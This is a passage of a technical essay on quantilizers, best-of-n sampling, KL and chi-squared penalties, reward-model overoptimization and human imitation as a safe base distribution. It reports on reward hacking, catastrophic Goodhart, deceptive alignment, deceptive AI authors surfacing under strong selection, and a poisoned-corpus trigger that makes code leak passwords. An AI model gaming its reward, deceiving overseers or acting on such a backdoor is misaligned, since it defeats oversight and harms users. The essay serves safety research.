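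Best-of-16 therefore has the same worst-case bound as a 1/16-quantilizer but scores lower on average. About 36% of the time, none of its 16 draws is in the top sixteenth of γ, so its pick falls outside that range. On average, its pick beats 94.1% of base responses (16/17), compared with 96.9% for the quantilizer.

| Rule | Limit on density ratio | Average quantile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
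| 1/16-quantilizer | 16 | 0.969 | 2.77 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 0.16-quantilizer | 6.25 | 0.92 | 1.83 |

The last two rows have almost the same KL divergence, but best-of-16 scores higher. So quantilizing is more efficient if designers are limiting the worst case, and best-of-n is more efficient if they are limiting KL divergence.

The 1.84 nats comes from the standard formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. In their counterexample, the base model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so unlikely that the n draws rarely contain duplicates, which is normal for long texts.

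Designers can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing more samples. If they draw 160 responses and pick at random among the best ten, each response in the batch has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the density ratio is again at most 16. The average quantile rises to 0.966, but this takes ten times as many samples.

Some variants of best-of-n also limit the ratio between an output's new probability and its probability under the base model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a soft version, which picks among the n draws at random but favours high scores. Its ratio can't exceed n, because its pick is still one of n draws. The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples each time. The paper's formula implies that the maximum ratio for this method is the average number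 of samples.

### Why a KL penalty is weaker

With a KL penalty of weight β, training aims to maximize the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from γ. The policy that does this best gives each response a probability proportional to

$$
\gamma(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}
$$

The density ratio now depends on the size of the score, not only its rank. Suppose all responses score about the same except one, which the base model gives once in a million times and the reward model badly overrates. The optimal policy gives that response 10% of the time if its score is 11.6β above the rest, and 90% of the time if the gap is 16β.

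Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a formula for the KL divergence that results from moving probability onto a single output. For a move from one in a million to 10%, it comes to

$$
0.1 \ln(100{,}000) + 0.9 \ln(0.9) \approx 1.06 \text{ nats}
$$

A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a q of about 0.35. It can't make any response more than 2.9 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the rare response's probability stays below three in a million. The KL policy makes that response 100,000 times as likely, so if the response accounts for all the hidden cost, the policy's expected cost is 100,000k.

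KL divergence can stay small even when a response becomes 100,000 times more likely, because the logarithm turns that factor into 11.5 and the average counts it for only the tenth of outputs that give the response. Rarity under the base model γ therefore gives little protection. Raising a response from one in a trillion to 10% would produce a KL divergence of only about 2.4 nats.

A chi-squared penalty, which averages the ratio itself, is in between. For each measure, the next table sets the budget to the divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer and shows the highest probability that budget allows for a response with a base probability of one in a million.

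| What the designers limit | Budget | Highest possible probability | Increase over γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 0.001% | 10 times |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3% | 3,000 times |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 20% | 200,000 times |

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. A KL penalty on such a policy would therefore be negligible.

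For example, if scores follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the average is 2 and the probability of a score above a million is one in a trillion. A policy that produces such a score once in 10,000 responses, and otherwise copies γ, raises the average by about 200 with a KL divergence below 0.002 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would raise the average by about 0.002. If scores are instead exponentially distributed, raising the average by 200 requires a KL divergence of about 195 nats.

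If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, such a policy scores very highly but is no better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that loosening the penalty raises true value without limit when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a light tail but no upper limit.

Heavy-tailed errors also remove the benefit of narrowing a quantile. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to what it is under γ as the cut-off score rises indefinitely. But the quantilizer's density-ratio limit still holds at each q.

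To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word pieces). They also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

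That is fairly good evidence that these two models were light-tailed, but both are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers' positive result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they thought real errors probably are not.

Designers can avoid the problem by bounding the score. If they replace each score with its percentile under γ, as Khalaf and colleagues do to simplify their analysis, U lies between 0 and 1 and the density ratio of the KL-optimal policy is at most 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))). For β = 1/16, this bound is almost exactly 16. Percentiles discard how far one response outscores another, which is the information a KL-penalized system exploits.

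The other option is to change the penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue for the chi-squared divergence because its penalty rises exponentially with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the KL penalty rises only linearly. Their theory penalizes the square root of the divergence, with a weight of √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the proxy reward, where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The weight is 0.44 standard deviations when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5.

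In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37 on it, and training on the proxy with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The median over five runs was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. Using a penalty clearly mattered, but the 0.13 gap between the two penalties is small next to the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The larger reward model was also an imperfect measure of the true reward, since the researchers found that a model could hack it too, given enough optimization.

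### Experiments on over-optimizing a reward model

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

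The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)
$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

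Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score falls back to the base model's level at four times the KL divergence of its peak. For example, if the gold score peaked at n = 32, the entire gain would be lost by about n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is about 7.4 instead of four.

Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons there was almost no improvement. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

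Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy would be real, and the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must have a different form or that another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

They found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but didn't improve the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. They warned against using KL to compare methods, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

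The same rise and fall appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Models are known to game preference scores by writing longer responses, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

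Later work focused on selection at inference time. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the responses it scored highest. When it was wrong for the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50.

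They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with 25% of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When the proxy was hackable, their tuning method found the turning point. But the method needs a sample of true rewards. Designers can get one if the true reward is merely expensive to measure, for example by asking a stronger model to judge, but not if it includes a hidden cost that nobody can recognize.

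In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) also proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical size. Their alternative uses rejection sampling to apply a chi-squared penalty, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. The best policy under this penalty drops everything below a cut-off score, as a quantilizer does, but above the cut-off its density ratio to the base distribution rises linearly with the score. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the alternative's accuracy did not fall.

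How much optimization a proxy can support also depends on how much data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a model in which true rewards are normally distributed. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$
\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}
$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. On this account, collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies at most about 2.3 more nats, which is what best-of-n uses when n grows tenfold.

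They tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score over values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. M and √M fitted much worse. For the larger proxies, √(log M) had a statistically significant advantage over all three alternatives when the labels had no noise.

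These experiments measure average quality, so they are a poor test of the guarantee quantilizers were designed to give. A response that does enormous harm once in a million draws would hardly affect any of these curves. A KL budget chosen to maximize the average gold score could still permit the 100,000-fold increase described above.

### When each round resets the reference

Some published recipes for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, drop the KL penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Others keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a more recent version of the model being trained. Leading companies disclose little about how they train their newest models, so it's hard to tell how common each choice is now.

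Resetting the reference removes the long-run limit. Suppose developers run best-of-4, train a new model to reproduce the winners, and use that model as the base for the next round. If the training were perfect, two rounds would be equivalent to best-of-16, because the best of four winners from groups of four is the best of all sixteen. Ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, even though each round draws only four responses per winner.

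No single round looks alarming, since each has a density ratio of at most 4 and a KL divergence of about 0.64 nats relative to the model before it. The ten divergences add up to about 6.4 nats, but the final model diverges from the original by about 12.9 nats, and the bound on its expected hidden cost is more than a million times k.

A KL penalty with resets behaves the same way. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(U/β), so ten rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty a tenth as large. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1, each round moves the model 0.5 nats from its predecessor, but the distance from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds and reaches 50 nats after ten. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without an explicit penalty, the KL divergence from the original model also grew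 approximately with the square of the number of steps.

Their training algorithm contained an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. This penalty slowed the drift and seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty against the original model, though they could not explain why. Slower drift is useful if developers stop training in time. But a k measured on the original model gives no information about a model trained against a succession of newer references, unless developers also track the density ratio against the original.

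### Training a quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling needs roughly n samples for each response, and batch quantilizing needs roughly 1/q. Generating sixteen samples per response is practical, but generating a million usually takes too much compute. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one respondent called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

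A commenter raised it under Taylor's original 2015 post. When q is very small, the system has to search for good actions instead of waiting for γ to produce one, and there seemed to be no practical algorithm for that. Nor could ordinary training help, because the designers can't observe the hidden cost. The commenter proposed guarding only against cost functions that a model can learn efficiently, and training two networks against each other. One way to write their game is

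$$
\max_{P}\;\min_{c \in C}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[c] + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]
$$

The first network chooses the policy P. The second chooses c from C, the set of non-negative cost functions it can represent. If C contained every non-negative cost function, the game would enforce Taylor's conservative cost constraint, and the solution would be the q-quantilizer. Estimating the last two terms requires only samples from P and γ, not knowledge of the real hidden cost.

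A reply described the second network as a bettor. It sees an action and may bet that the action came from the system rather than the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it wins one unit if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, so it can profit only from actions that are more than 100 times as likely under the system as under the base distribution.

The guarantee then covers only harms that the second network can detect. Suppose the base model occasionally writes code with a subtle security flaw, and the second network can't distinguish flawed code from sound code. The system could put the flaw in every program without triggering a penalty. Checking the limit can also require many samples. If the system always produces a certain kind of response, the limit requires γ to produce that kind with a probability of at least q, and confirming this takes on the order of 1/q samples from γ. The game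 does this sampling during training, so it doesn't have to be repeated each time the system is used.

Language models allow a more direct check, because a developer can compute the exact probability that each model gives to a response. A designer could train a system P by any method and then accept each response with probability

$$
\min\left(1,\; \frac{\gamma(a)}{q\,P(a)}\right)
$$

drawing again after a rejection. If a share Z of responses passes, the accepted ones have a density ratio of at most 1/(qZ). With q = 0.01 and half the responses accepted, the limit is 200, and it holds whatever the training did.

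The difficulty is that Z may be tiny. If each token in a 500-token response is 5% more likely than under the base model, the whole response is about 40 billion times more likely. Most of that increase may reflect harmless changes in style, but the filter would still reject nearly everything. The filter is usable only if training has already kept the system's distribution over whole responses close to γ.

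The simplest way to produce each answer with a single draw is to train a model to imitate the sampling rule. Developers run best-of-n or a quantilizer on many training prompts, then train the model on the selected responses. Carey built his quantilizers this way from human demonstrations, and Beirami and colleagues list several projects that do it with best-of-n. The trained model only approximates the rule, so its density ratio can exceed n where the imitation is inaccurate.

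## Human imitation as the base distribution

Every guarantee so far assumes that γ is safe. Taylor, Carey and Jermyn all suggest human behaviour as a candidate, which is attractive because people already live with the harm it does. Accountants make mistakes and doctors miss diagnoses, and societies have insurers and courts to deal with the results. Nobody could list the hidden harm of everything an accountant might do, but clients accept the average harm that comes from letting accountants work. If γ matched what accountants do, a 0.1-quantilizer would cause, on average, at most ten times the harm that clients already accept.

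*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that an agent that imitates aligned people well enough should be aligned too, but that imitation alone may fall short. A perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it copies, apart from gains in speed and consistency. The demonstrations also have to come from experts, and much of experts' thinking barely shows in their actions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same limit on performance and suggests raising it by asking a model to predict people it has never seen, including people who would exist only under some imagined condition. Even then, the model can't go beyond what some conceivable human could do.

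A quantilizer can outperform the human it imitates by selecting from that human's best attempts. If one in a thousand of a mathematician's attempts at a problem succeeds, a 0.001-quantilizer over those attempts could succeed nearly every time, provided that U scores correct proofs above incorrect ones.

We accept the harm people normally cause only within human limits on scale and speed, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that imitating people becomes more worrying when the system can exceed those limits. Suppose one email in 100,000 leaks a secret. Someone who sends 50 emails a day leaks one about every five and a half years. A perfect imitator that sends a million a day leaks ten secrets daily, and a 0.1-quantilizer might leak a hundred.

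People also don't have to be trustworthy in every respect for γ to be useful. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell assume only that the demonstrators avoid the outcomes the designers want to prevent. An office worker who would never help build a weapon may still pad an expense claim, so k can be negligible for one kind of harm and substantial for another.

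### When one person is too predictable

In an online discussion of Taylor's and Carey's work, a commenter asked what happens when the model of the human is very accurate. It might predict with near certainty that the person will take one particular action, which leaves a quantilizer nothing to choose from. If the model is less accurate, the small probabilities it gives to other actions reflect the quirks of the learning algorithm more than they reflect the person.

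Suppose the model assigns 99.9% probability to one action and spreads the remaining 0.1% over actions that all score higher. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the predicted action 99% of the time, so it does little more than imitate. A quantilizer avoids that action entirely only if q is 0.001 or less, and then it chooses only among actions that the person almost certainly wouldn't take. The k/q bound still holds if the model's probabilities for those actions are accurate, but the model has the least data on them.

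The commenter wondered whether the person could randomize on purpose, and didn't see how. The person who replied had no great answer either, but pointed out that people often pass over a plan because it never occurred to them, not because they judged it bad. The designers could therefore vary the starting conditions and collect the actions that result. For example, they could reorder a list of options, make the room slightly warmer, or have the person think of a random word just before deciding.

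For example, suppose a manager is choosing a supplier, and the designers predict her choice under 1,000 such variations. They predict A in 900 cases, B in 80 and C in 20. If U is highest for C and lowest for A, a 0.1-quantilizer picks B 80% of the time and C 20%, and she might easily have chosen either.

The reply conceded that varying the circumstances can go wrong. If the temperature is changed to vary a decision about whether to wear a jacket, the action suits the altered temperature and not the real one. When q is small, the quantilizer also selects the circumstances along with the action, and it may keep only the few variations in which the manager was distracted enough to sign a bad contract that scores highly on U. The bound still holds if k is measured over all the variations, but the k that people know from her record comes from her ordinary working days.

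Sampling from many people gives a wider spread without inventing circumstances, and Cohen and colleagues mention randomly sampled humans as a possible trusted policy. But the tail then contains unusual people as well as unusual ideas. If one insurance agent in a hundred lies to customers and outsells all the others, a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks by sales imitates only the liars.

### A copy with small errors

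So far γ has been the true distribution of human actions, but designers only have an imitator, γ̂ (gamma-hat), trained on a finite record of those actions. The standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance, D, the largest difference between the probabilities that γ̂ and γ assign to any set of actions. If D is 0.001, the imitator is at most 0.1 percentage points more likely than the human to take any given kind of action.

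Suppose every hidden cost lies between 0 and some maximum C. The imitator's mean cost exceeds the human's by

$$
\sum_a \big(\hat\gamma(a)-\gamma(a)\big)\,c(a) \;\le\; C \sum_{a:\,\hat\gamma(a)>\gamma(a)} \big(\hat\gamma(a)-\gamma(a)\big) \;=\; C\,D
$$

The inequality drops the actions that the imitator takes too rarely and charges the full C for the excess on all the others. So the mean cost under γ̂ is at most k + CD. A quantilizer that draws from γ̂ obeys the usual bound relative to γ̂, which gives

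$$
\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{k + C\,D}{q}
$$

Narrowing the quantile therefore multiplies both the human's own harm and the imitation error by 1/q. If k = 0.01, C = 1,000 and q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 1 with an exact copy of the human. With D = 0.001 the limit rises to 101, nearly all of it from the imitator's mistakes. Once q falls to D, the limit is at least C and no longer constrains the cost.

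This proof, unlike the original, requires an upper bound on the harm a single action can cause, because an imperfect imitation may put its misplaced probability on the most harmful action.

Training does little to stop an imitator from giving a small probability to disastrous actions that no person would take. Designers usually train an imitator by reducing its log loss, the average of −ln γ̂(a) over actions that people really took. Suppose an imitator gives 0.1% of its probability to such disastrous actions and otherwise copies people perfectly. It gives every real action 99.9% of its proper probability, so its loss is higher than a perfect imitator's by −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. If each action is a 500-token document, the difference is about 0.000002 nats per token.

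A single draw from this imitator causes a disaster one time in a thousand. If the disasters outrank everything else on U, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one 10% of the time, picking the best of 1,000 draws causes one about 63% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer always causes one. The human's k for these disasters is zero, so using it in the original bound would give zero expected harm.

The opposite mistake raises the loss far more. If people take some action 0.1% of the time and the imitator assigns it a probability of one in a billion, the loss rises by about 0.013 nats, thirteen times as much. As the imitator's probability for an action people sometimes take approaches zero, the loss rises without limit. Training therefore favours imitators that assign a little probability to every action.

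Designers can't simply wait for the loss to get low enough, either. They see the total loss but not how much of it is error, since they don't know how predictable people really are. And even a known error gives only a weak limit on D. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, D is at most the square root of half the excess loss. An excess of 0.001 nats guarantees only that D is below about 2.2%, and getting the guarantee down to 0.1% takes an excess of two millionths of a nat. (Drawing samples from the imitator would expose a 0.1% disaster rate fairly quickly, but not a rate of one in ten million.)

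### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues show that the same gap defeats KL penalties, because a system can stay arbitrarily close to a good imitator and still be arbitrarily far from the human. Suppose a trusted human never takes some action, but both the imitator and the final system take it 0.1% of the time. The human's KL divergence from the imitator can be as low as about 0.001 nats, and the system's can be zero. Yet the system's KL divergence from the human is infinite, because the system sometimes takes an action the human never takes.

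The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, each in the form of a program. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the data best, and acts on the weighted average of their predictions.

Suppose an event has never happened in the data, such as the system being about to email the White House. For any hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is a second one that agrees with it until that event and then predicts that the demonstrator will do whatever scores highly on U. The two have made identical predictions so far, so the data cannot have separated them. The second hypothesis is a longer program, because it has to recognize the event, compute U and search for a good policy. If it needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 1/2^Δ of the first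 one's weight.

After the event, the imitator assigns a probability of roughly 1/2^Δ to a policy that pursues U outright. With Δ = 20, that is about one in a million. A KL-penalised system can switch to this policy for a total penalty of about 14 nats. The system incurs this penalty only once, because after the switch the imitator assigns the behaviour high probability.

More data barely helps, because longer training affects the bound only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, and that happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

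How bad this is for a quantilizer depends on Δ, which the theorem doesn't specify. If Δ is 20 and the quantilizer makes one draw over whole policies, a q of 0.01 raises the policy's probability from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. That is much better than the KL case, in which a large enough budget makes the switch certain. But with a q of one in a million, the quantilizer could select that policy every time. If Δ is 1,000, a single draw with any practical q has almost no chance of selecting it, but a system that quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.5 could end up following it after 1,000 decisions.

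In the paper's experiment, a language-model agent learned to give empty replies. The agent played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open model, generated the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward was the sentiment of each student reply, which a separate program rated from 0 to 1. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agent scored reasonably well when neither side said anything.

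A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data contains a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people being imitated. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, silence was at least as common. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

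This is suggestive, but it comes from six agents built on one model, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general. As the theory predicts, the imitator did not readily rule out silence, which is a simple behaviour, but silence doesn't get its simplicity from maximizing reward.

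One LessWrong reader of Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued that a system that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it as well, so imitation need not be the weaker guide. Another replied that reward extrapolates further than behaviour, because people can recognize a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. If a quantilizer's γ is a perfect copy of human behaviour, it gives those unfamiliar steps almost no probability, so it rules out good surprises along with bad ones.

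### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the imitator. It builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which proposed an imitator that hands the decision back to the human when its hypotheses disagree. At each step, the imitator keeps the hypotheses that are still reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human for help.

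Suppose two hypotheses remain. One assigns 60% probability to action A, 39.9% to action B and 0.1% to a disaster. The other assigns 50% each to A and B. The imitator takes A 50% of the time and B 39.9% of the time, asks for help the remaining 10.1% of the time, and never causes the disaster.

If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses it keeps, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. That would remove the error term from a quantilizer's bound. If asking for help is treated as an action that ranks last and takes the leftover probability, any other action has probability at most γ̂(a)/q, which is at most γ(a)/q. The bound is then k/q again, without C or D.

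The imitator keeps the true hypothesis with high probability if its standard for discarding hypotheses is loose enough. But a looser standard leaves more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. The requests become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all future steps is finite. The decline can still be fairly slow, with the probability of a request falling only a little faster than one over the cube root of the number of decisions, which would be around one in a hundred after a million decisions.

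Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a realistic scale. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. Five models trained on the same text may all make the same mistake, in which case they won't disagree.

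### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, also argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitation itself is safe. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who expects such a takeover has to explain how training would fail so badly.

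One objection is that some people have wanted to take over the world but lacked the ability, so the historical record doesn't show what someone would do with that much power. This seems right to me, and it weakens the first half of the argument. The second half doesn't depend on ability, since few people would choose extinction under any circumstances. But an imitator could still do a great deal of harm short of that.

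Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper rebuts six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. One comes from David Krueger, who suggested that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first from examples of the second. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever pursued a goal optimally in the relevant sense, which would mean seizing the world's resources to make success more certain. An imitator also has to fit all its data, and the hypothesis that people act like people in nearly all contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few is complicated.

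Yet that cumbersome hypothesis is nearly the same as the hypothesis in the theorem about unprecedented events, which switches from human behaviour to pursuing U at a particular moment. The two results are consistent because being cumbersome gives the hypothesis a small but nonzero weight. An imitator that samples from its distribution will almost never act on the hypothesis, but a system that searches the distribution for high scores may find it.

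Cohen and Hutter's defence covers q = 1, and possibly values of q not far below it. It doesn't extend to very small q. A flaw that appears once in a million draws hardly makes an imitator distinguishable from a person, but a quantilizer with a very small q could still select for it. In their conclusion, they similarly distinguish imitators from agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term. The value of q determines where a quantilizer falls between the two.

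Cohen and Hutter's other main target is the fear of deceptive alignment, in which training produces a system with its own goals that imitates people faithfully until deployment to avoid being corrected. They answer that such a system must contain a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the part with its own goals only has to approve that output, which they consider trivial. Each training step adjusts the network towards better predictions, so training should gradually remove parts that contribute nothing. They don't treat this argument as conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network, particularly on whether the two parts share components.

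If the model imitating humans has aims of its own, the damage to a quantilizer would be severe. The theory treats γ̂ as a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on how samples are selected. A model with its own aims could tailor its plans to the selection rule, and a k measured in testing would give no information about its behaviour afterwards.

### Who else is in the model

A language model learns from text by many different people, so sampling an answer from it also means sampling an author. Jermyn proposes using a prompt to select the author. The prompt tells the model that it is a good person with a certain task and asks for that person's plan. The model may still imitate someone who only believes he is good, since that person fits the prompt equally well.

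With q = 1, the result is about as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Asking for an *extremely capable* good person makes the result more useful but adds some risk. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. As Jermyn says, this danger comes with giving anyone more capability and isn't specific to AI.

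Drawing many samples and keeping the best one changes which authors appear. The chosen plan may come from the same biologist on her best day, from a biologist more brilliant than anyone alive, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and good biologist. We have no reason to expect a text predictor to give such an AI zero probability. Jermyn expected rare, non-human authors to appear more often as q shrinks, and saw no way to prevent it.

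The size of the effect depends on how the deceptive authors' plans score. Suppose one plan in 100,000 comes from a deceptive author. Also suppose that each group's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for ordinary plans and 4 for deceptive ones.

| q | Deceptive share of the slice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 6% |
| 0.00001 | 36% |
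| 0.000001 | 95% |

At q = 0.01 the deceptive author is a minor risk, but when q is one in a million the system almost always picks that author's plans. If the deceptive plans scored no better than the rest, their share would stay at 0.001% for every q. Jermyn's worry therefore depends on U favouring these plans, which is plausible if their authors are more capable than people or better at writing what a judge wants to read.

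Jermyn concluded that quantilizing a generative model offers little advantage over using the model directly, since whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computing power, since drawing a thousand samples gives only about ten bits of selection. He suspected that the same computing power would be more useful in a bigger model.

A reply to the post disputed the comparison, arguing that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that isn't built on a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild filtering. The replier thought the statistical trade-off mattered fairly little compared with the danger that the training distribution isn't safe. To save compute, developers could train a second model on the filtered outputs. I find this persuasive within those limits, but it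 means giving up on using a very small q.

Another reply suggested feeding a model's outputs back to it as new training data, so that its imitation of a fairly good biologist slowly improves and nobody has to ask for a superhuman one. Jermyn granted that this might avoid a sudden jump to simulating a deceptive AI, but he didn't find it very comforting, because there could easily be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous, misaligned model. The retraining also moves the model away from the original human data, as repeated rounds of best-of-n do.

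Some of the non-human authors come from human writing about AI. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and then acts out the rest of the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human storyteller doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one will produce a story rather than a working plan. This is a good reply for a single sample, but it is less reassuring when a quantilizer keeps only the few plans in a million that look most likely to succeed. Smaller harms also don't require superhuman planning, since any competent novelist can write an AI that lies to its operators.

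Deliberately planted text is harder to guard against. Suppose an attacker gets a few hundred pages into a training corpus of billions, each containing an odd phrase followed by computer code that leaks passwords. The phrase rarely appears elsewhere, so the imitator may learn that leaking code is what normally follows it. Averaged over all prompts, the imitator's distance D from ordinary human behaviour is tiny, and learning the pattern even lowers the training loss. But after that phrase, D is close to 1. The bound (k + CD)/q then gives no guarantee for any q, including q = 1, where the system only imitates.

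The error has to be small for the prompt the system is given, and a loss averaged over billions of prompts gives little information about any particular one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same difficulty in ordinary use. Operators can't anticipate every context in which people will use a model, or every persona those contexts will elicit, so ensuring that an imitator of humans behaves well in all of them remains an open problem.

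## Other ways to obtain a base distribution

Designers who don't trust an imitator can build γ without copying anyone. The simplest way is to list the available options and give each one the same probability. This requires no data about people, but the designers have to trust that harmful options make up only a small share of the list.

### How designers count the options

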